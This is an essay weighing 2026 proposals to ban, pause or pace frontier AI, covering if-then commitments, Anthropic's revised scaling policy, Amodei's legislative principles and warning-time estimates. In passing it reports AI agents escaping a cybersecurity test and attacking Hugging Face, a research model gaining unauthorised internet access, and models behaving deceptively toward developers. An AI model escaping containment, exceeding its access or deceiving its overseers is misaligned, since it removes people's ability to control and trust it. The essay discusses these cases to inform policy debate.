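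Some commentators see nothing extraordinary in the attack. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames neglect of basic engineering that could have "perfectly prevented this incident". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's phrase for failures that complex, tightly linked systems eventually produce. These explanations do not require a malicious machine, but they are not very comforting. If Khlaaf is right, a leading developer skipped the ordinary precautions on which the case for treating AI as normal depends. Perrow thought that society should abandon some accident-prone technologies, including nuclear power.

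The response to the attack gives some support to the case for resilience. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. A supporter of prohibition would reply that Hugging Face would not have needed this help if nobody had trained the attacking models.

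### Freedom to build

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, responded to Sanders and Casar's bill on the day they announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that AI's benefits "are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside more capable systems, and warned that China would not stop.

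Castro's comparison is uneven because the tangible benefits come from existing AI, most of which the bill would probably leave on sale. The ban would take away the benefits of future systems, which are speculative too. His better point is that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs, so a ban could do real harm. Since he objects to acting on predictions, a demonstrated danger that testing and security could not contain ought to change his mind. Restrictionists doubt that anyone could safely demonstrate such a danger with a superintelligence.

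Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, made the general argument in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that society should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Scher and colleagues believe they have made that case, so they could agree with Thierer's rule and still disagree with him about how much evidence a compelling case requires.

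Encryption is one of the best precedents for Thierer's default. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials were right that criminals would use it, but they badly underestimated its value to everyone else. Restrictionists can answer that encryption software does not pursue goals or break into other computers on its own.

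Supporters of open models, whose files anyone can download, think restriction is itself dangerous. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for anyone who wanted to slow recursive self-improvement. The laboratory with the best model would stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent an imbalance of power. It would be less effective at stopping the frontier, since a rival could use the best model to build a better one. Howard himself would prefer to open up self-improvement as widely as possible. Evidence that widely available models helped attackers much more than defenders would count heavily against him, and by the time it emerged, nobody could recall the files.

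### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the agency that regulates them, or shape its rules to keep out competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major American airline in 40 years. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of seeking something similar.

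In November Sacks called Amodei's plan for audits, risk assessments and waiting periods obvious regulatory capture. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but that the plan did "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. An audit that a large company can easily afford could ruin a start-up. Townhall argues that liability is different because it grows with what a product does.

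The problem is real, but lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers, and a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing or capability exempts them automatically. Sacks's complaint fits the Sanders–Casar pause better, because the pause would forbid anyone to fine-tune a model above its threshold, and fine-tuning is a common way to customize a model. Axios adds that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards.

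Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that its leaders "aren't faking it". The company has since made the largest stock market debut in history, and its shares rose more than 10% on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak support for Sacks. Sincere people can also propose rules that happen to suit them, so it is more useful to ask whom a rule would exclude. A permanent ban on superintelligence would exclude Anthropic and OpenAI from the product they are racing to build, which makes regulatory capture a poor explanation for that proposal.

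Sacks did suggest a test in a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that he would take a failure to do so as proof that they were after regulatory capture. Both companies have since delayed work on new models, which ought to earn them some goodwill by his standard, although the delays are short.

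His advice also leaves a legal problem unresolved. Sacks told the companies to stop asking for antitrust exemptions, then said that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. A company that slows down alone avoids that problem but may lose its place to the other.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, also distrusts Amodei's plan, but he wants more government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. He objects to companies setting their own pace or writing their own rules, because they can revise their promises whenever these become inconvenient.

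Karpf's example is the outside evaluators whom Amodei invited to work inside Anthropic. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they face heavy fines if they refuse. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desks did, many would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He expected the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

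Giving the evaluators legal powers and independent pay would answer much of this objection. Amodei moved partly toward this position in November, when he wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied. Sen. Bernie Sanders draws a stronger conclusion from the same distrust, saying in a statement from his office that the public, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs," must determine humanity's future.

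### The Trump administration's exception

In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI a goal of federal policy. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration opposed burdening the industry with bureaucracy at such an early stage, but also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump urged companies to continue and said the industry was already regulated enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

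Later that month the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as mostly voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, that left room for later regulation. Trump has called for "self-policing". Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, a government that starts with voluntary audits may learn less from compulsory ones later.

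Nevertheless, on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the order was in one respect more extraordinary than Sanders and Casar's bill, because it bypassed Congress. It also suggests that a specific threat to national security could change the administration's mind much faster than forecasts about superintelligence would.

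Sacks fears what a future government would do with a permanent power to approve models. He told a podcast in November that regulators would demand changes in the name of fighting disinformation, creating "a surveillance and censorship state". That is a good reason to confine any such power to listed dangers and let courts review its use. Republican senators had already begun negotiating a similar bill with a Democrat before the November election. Freedom Bunker reports that it would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, which is more protection than Anthropic had in June.

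## The case for slowing down and stopping only on evidence

Some people who fear advanced AI would let development continue but agree now on what would stop it. They began with if-then commitments, which restrict nobody until a test finds a danger. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies also endorsed pacing, which slows development before any model has failed a test. Amodei recommends both, but they need separate arguments because an if-then commitment barely affects a company that never builds a dangerous model, while pacing slows that company anyway.

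### A promise with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer first chooses a tripwire, the capability that will require new protections. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

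Stopping only on evidence requires testing whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Researchers could instead have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. In 2024 testers mostly asked models questions about biology and chemistry, which is much cheaper. Answering such questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that fails probably wouldn't be much help, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. These tests therefore stop being useful once models do well on them, when it starts to matter whether the models are dangerous.

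A model with the tripwire capability needs two safeguards. Users who try hard to get the dangerous advice must reliably fail, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model's files. A "red team", whose job is to defeat the protections, can check them before release. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs, since there is no point in training a model that the developer is not allowed to keep. He also suggested a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show that a model is getting close to the capability.

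Karnofsky presented this as a compromise. People who thought the capability would arrive soon could expect protection soon, while people who thought it would never arrive would have agreed to little more than some tests. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this sort, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Some promises were firmer than others. OpenAI would stop developing a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols" and decided case by case which safeguards each capability required.

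### What became of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the early versions followed Karnofsky's steps closely. In March 2025, Anthropic split its tripwire for AI research into two, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and one for the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of AI. More dangerous capabilities required stricter AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. At level 3, the model's files had to be secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a government would find the theft expensive.

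Anthropic's original policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic removed that duty in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It had made a smaller change in May 2025, when it lengthened the list of attackers that its level 3 security did not have to stop.

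Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force since April, now separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, which is mainly to publish a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers the old safety levels. Suppose a new Claude model could give an amateur the help that Karnofsky feared. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to install the required protections or stop. Now it would assess the danger in a risk report, which outsiders might review, and then decide what to do. It may well hold the model back, as it has done before, but it no longer has a general duty to do so. Another appendix covers commitments related to competitors, so what Anthropic promises now depends partly on what its rivals do.

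People still argue about whether Anthropic broke its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conceded that Karnofsky's 2024 article relied mainly on government policy and allowed for escape clauses, but thought it would be odd to read the promise to delay "if needed" as lapsing whenever competitors carried on. Karnofsky had already warned that responsible developers might end up keeping such commitments while others ignored them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers consider the promise broken, and that some of them conclude no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

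That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic has since accepted real delays. But competition was a poor reason to drop this particular promise, since Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and in this industry a company that stops could lose its lead to rivals close behind.

In October 2026, Anthropic began to treat the speed of research as a separate problem. It planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

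### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case they were needed. More people signed after publication, and Marketing AI Institute counted more than 1,300 signatures. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a passage that thezvi quotes.

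OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before. Altman, who had long favoured going faster, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

In September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and called for slowing down immediately. The same attack and AI's growing role in building its successors had convinced him. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since found evidence of this growing role, after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its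 latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, deceive people to any significant extent or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve those problems by studying such models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

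The essay *We're Not Ready*, published in October 2023, took a different view of that year, placing the best models already "in the zone" where researchers could learn a huge amount from them. Amodei's reasoning could also be used to put off slowing down for one generation of models after another, because a more capable model will nearly always teach researchers more than the current one. He needs the further claim that dangerous capabilities are now close, which is why his forecast of a catastrophic swarm within 6 to 12 months matters so much to his case.

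Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the same access as employees so that the evaluators could verify the companies' promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law might forbid such an agreement. The third step was to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, and he expected that progress would still "seem fast".

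### Five principles for a law

By June 2026 Amodei already thought that the policies Anthropic had mostly supported, such as transparency rules and chip export controls, were not enough. Amodei explained that stronger rules had been hard to design while AI's radical effects lay in the future and nobody knew what form they would take. The November essay outlines what he wants Congress to pass:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the dangers each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents to the public.
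2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require every frontier company to admit them, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
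5. Pacing the frontier. The government could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The fifth principle is an if-then commitment that the state would enforce. It would impose on the whole industry roughly the rule that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, since a law would bind its competitors too. The company's own policy is therefore now weaker than the law its chief executive wants.

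The waiting period would apply even if a new model passed every test. People would have two or three months to study the model before it helped develop the next one, and researchers would keep working with older models in the meantime. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He wants to prevent full self-improvement, but not to forbid AI from helping with routine work, such as writing code to filter data, as it already does much of the time at the laboratories.

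The wait has an advantage over a ban on fully automated research, because lawmakers would not have to decide how much human involvement in research is enough. But someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Amodei still rejects a pause, citing rivalry, benefits and safety as he always has. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He can accept a wait of 60 to 90 days because it would use up only part of that lead, whereas an indefinite halt would use up all of it. He therefore wants to slow China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει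 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence, such as a test result or an accident, would convince him of this, and thezvi doubts that he would find out in time if he were wrong.

On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. This would restrict ability itself, whereas Amodei's wait restricts only how fast ability grows. Like the Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence, the limit would rely on comparing AI with people, which is a poor guide to danger.

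### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to stop or delay some of their own work. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was close to stopping on evidence, because the company stopped after something went wrong and restarted only once it had changed its safeguards. OpenAI itself decided that the new safeguards were good enough.

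Anthropic, by contrast, postponed training its next model without an incident prompting it. It mainly wanted to protect the model's files from theft and improve alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These steps are a fairly concrete answer to Amodei's earlier question about what anyone would do with the time.

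These delays may not slow AI by much, however. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most of the progress carries over when training starts. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

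Lifland estimates that the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. He generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the wait alone would give Amodei much less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

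Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody else saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because its October share prospectus reported a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic described the delay in the prospectus as a precaution against theft. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new frontier models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

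Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

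Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, as InfoCom reports, that a single company backing out of voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic, his own company, had backed out of such a commitment in February, which reflects poorly on it but makes his argument for a law more convincing.

### Can a threshold hold when somebody reaches it?

Supporters of a ban doubt that any tripwire will stop a company about to cross it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such commitments in 2020 might well have promised to pause if AI ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI has now done or nearly done these things, and development continues, so the essay proposes acting as if the commitment existed and stopping.

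A defender of thresholds can reply that people in 2020 would have set them badly. They might have assumed that the first deceptive AI would also be powerful, but it was a chatbot that researchers could study at little risk. Revising a threshold after learning something is sensible, but a company under pressure can nearly always find something it has learned to justify a revision. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers should not revise their own thresholds, especially when their next model is about to reach one.

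After a group of scientists recommended if-then commitments, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* drew the objection that such commitments meant racing "to the brink" and hoping to be able to stop there. Karnofsky's buffer is meant to prevent that, but it works only if ability grows gradually between tests. A waiting period helps somewhat by giving examiners time to look for abilities that earlier tests missed.

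The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks slowing down misses the point. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing a reduction to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85 and said that the driver ought to stop the car. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to loss of control, the waits would delay it by at most 84 days. Lifland's estimates suggest that the delay may be even shorter, since Häggström assumed that nothing would advance during a wait.

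Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone if necessary, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Amodei could reply that the race would continue with less careful companies in front. That would be a reason not to stop alone, but it would not show that Anthropic can't delay for more than 14 days. By Amodei's own account, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. Afterwards it still released two of the strongest models in the world.

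Lifland's plan lies between theirs. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed. He agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects officials to face disputed judgements under any legal procedure because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. For now he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which depends less on anyone's opinion of a model. Casar responded to the November essay, which had itself asked for a law, by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

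All these critics distrust companies that evaluate themselves. Anthropic gave METR access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. thezvi praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also expects that a company acting in bad faith could easily satisfy a legal requirement for a risk report while disclosing little. Amodei answers that the law should compel access and let the government act on the findings. That would fix the conflict of interest, but officials would still depend on companies for much of their information.

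### Does the trigger rest on speculation?

Opponents of advance limits complain that companies are preparing for dangers that exist mainly in forecasts. When Anthropic warned about self-improvement in June, the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before the warning.

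Karnofsky's reply works well for if-then commitments. If the forecast is wrong, no model reaches the tripwire, and the company has only paid for some tests. A sceptic can sign such a commitment without believing in the danger, provided that the tripwire describes something really dangerous and the test doesn't give false alarms. The sceptic would have a fair complaint if a threshold set low out of caution stopped a harmless model.

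This defence does not work for pacing, because a waiting period delays work by the same number of days whether or not the danger is real. Its supporters need evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, and they have some. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent about five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for the researchers. Narayanan's team got much worse results when it asked agents to reproduce the work behind whole research papers, so success on one open problem may not carry over to others. METR's finding about Anthropic is more direct because it concerns the speed of a real company, but readers cannot see most of the evidence behind it.

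According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He would need to define it in some detail, because an agency that can lengthen a 60-day wait "substantially" could turn a slowdown into a pause without a vote in Congress.

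## Would clear evidence of danger come in time?

Waiting for evidence of harm before stopping AI works only if the evidence comes while stopping is still possible. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it often comes too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s but could prove little. By the 1970s they had much stronger evidence that lead was harming children, but manufacturers had built their engines and refineries around the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

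Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. For AI, that is a reason to keep a model on its developer's servers instead of publishing its files, which nobody can take back. The advice is much less useful if nobody can correct the first serious mistake, as supporters of a ban believe would be the case with superintelligence.

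In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, introduced the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early on weak evidence or wait for proof that may come too late. Collingridge was concerned with the years in which a society comes to depend on an invention, whereas Bengio and colleagues worried that AI's abilities might suddenly jump. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting may also make AI harder to control, because the longer governments delay, the more likely AI chips are to spread too widely for reliable monitoring.

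The second edition, in February 2026, repeated the dilemma and reported a case in which companies had acted without proof. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help amateurs make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. That was a sensible response to doubt, but a fairly easy one, because the models still went on sale. Cancelling them because of the same doubt would have been much harder.

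### Who should produce the evidence?

Opponents of new AI rules often ask for "evidence-based" policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that governments need evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads them to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to document harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and companies choose which of their findings to publish. Casper and colleagues also recall the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

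The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Smokers were already dying, so researchers could count the deaths, and tobacco companies played down the danger of their product, while several AI executives talk openly about the danger of theirs. Nobody can count the victims of a superintelligence before it exists, so a government that insists on the sort of proof it had for tobacco can get it only after the disaster. But the lack of victims isn't a reason to believe in the danger.

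In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. They wanted governments to encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who examine the models. Narayanan, who opposes most advance limits, was a co-author. Casper and colleagues reach a similar position, with 15 regulatory goals meant mainly to help people find and study risks.

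The two groups disagree less about gathering evidence than about how much of it a government needs before doing anything more. Rules that produce information need little proof, because the information is useful whether the news is good or bad, and a mistaken rule mostly creates needless paperwork. A ban needs much more proof, but neither list specifies what finding would justify one, and a government could spend years gathering information while the models improved.

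### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that the evidence will ever be clear enough to make people act together. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of students who were alone reported it. Only one in ten did when two other people in the room, secretly working for the psychologists, ignored the smoke. The students could see the smoke but took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

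Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everybody know at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He expected nothing comparable for AGI, and he thought even its builders might not see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told Orville it was 50 years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

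Events have partly contradicted Yudkowsky. When more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, it became respectable to say that a slowdown might be necessary. But people responded to the warning very differently. Amodei wanted to slow down at once, while Trump told companies to keep going.

### How long would a warning last?

Suppose a capability doubles every T months, and the danger becomes clear when models have a fraction f of the capability they would need to do catastrophic harm. Reaching the harmful level would then take another log₂(1/f) doublings, so the warning would come T × log₂(1/f) months ahead. If people recognise the danger at a quarter of the harmful level, for instance, two doublings remain, or 2T months.

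| Danger becomes clear at | Warning if capability doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of the harmful level | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1/16 | 28 months | 16 months |
| 1/64 | 42 months | 24 months |

Recognising the danger at 1/64 of the harmful level instead of 1/4 means picking up a sign 16 times fainter, but it only triples the warning time. Faster progress shortens the warning time proportionally, whatever the level of detection. If progress is twice as fast, the warning is half as long.

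The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the first bans in it applied from February 2025. That interval of about 45 months is longer than any of the warnings in the table. ChatGPT appeared while the law was under negotiation, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which applied from August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

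If capability doubles every seven months, people would have to recognise the danger when models are at about 1/86 of the harmful level to get 45 months of warning, or at about 1/2,400 if it doubles every four months. A model that weak would probably look like a toy, and a politician who wanted to ban its successors would have trouble finding support.

Legislators can work faster than this. An EU ban on apps that use AI to undress people in photographs began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment that eventually included it, though that harm already had victims. Officials who already have the legal power can act faster still, as the US Commerce Department did in June with its order to Anthropic. Eight months' warning may therefore be plenty for a government that has prepared its powers, but far too short if it still has to write the law.

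The table also assumes a constant rate of progress. If the first doubling after the warning instead takes seven months, and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, six doublings take about 26 months instead of 42. Two doublings take 12.6 months instead of 14, so acceleration shortens long warnings the most. In this example, any number of doublings would take less than 35 months in total, though in practice a shortage of chips or some other limit would presumably slow progress. Recursive self-improvement could cause this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, points out that each faster round also leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next.

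### What is it that doubles?

The calculation needs a unit of capability, and researchers have not agreed on one. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. At that time, the best models could handle tasks of roughly an hour. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range was 6 to 98 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

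Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 169, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At the earlier rate, that five-point gain would have taken a little over four months, but it took about two. Two models are weak evidence of a new trend, and the index cannot give a doubling time because a score twice as high does not mean twice the capability, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

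ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar environments, shows the problem with measuring progress in percentages. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Going from 1% to 79% takes more than six doublings, or about one every five weeks, but a score of 79% cannot double again because the maximum is 100%.

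AI's capability has recently been doubling every few months or every few weeks, depending on the measure, and on some measures doubling is not meaningful. None of these measures tracks the ability to cause a catastrophe. The fraction f is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what level of capability would be harmful. Someone who can hack for a week may also differ in kind from someone who can hack for an hour, if only the first can break into a well-defended system.

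The same difficulty affects the best evidence that AI is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, so their impressions are a poor guide to the speed of the whole company.

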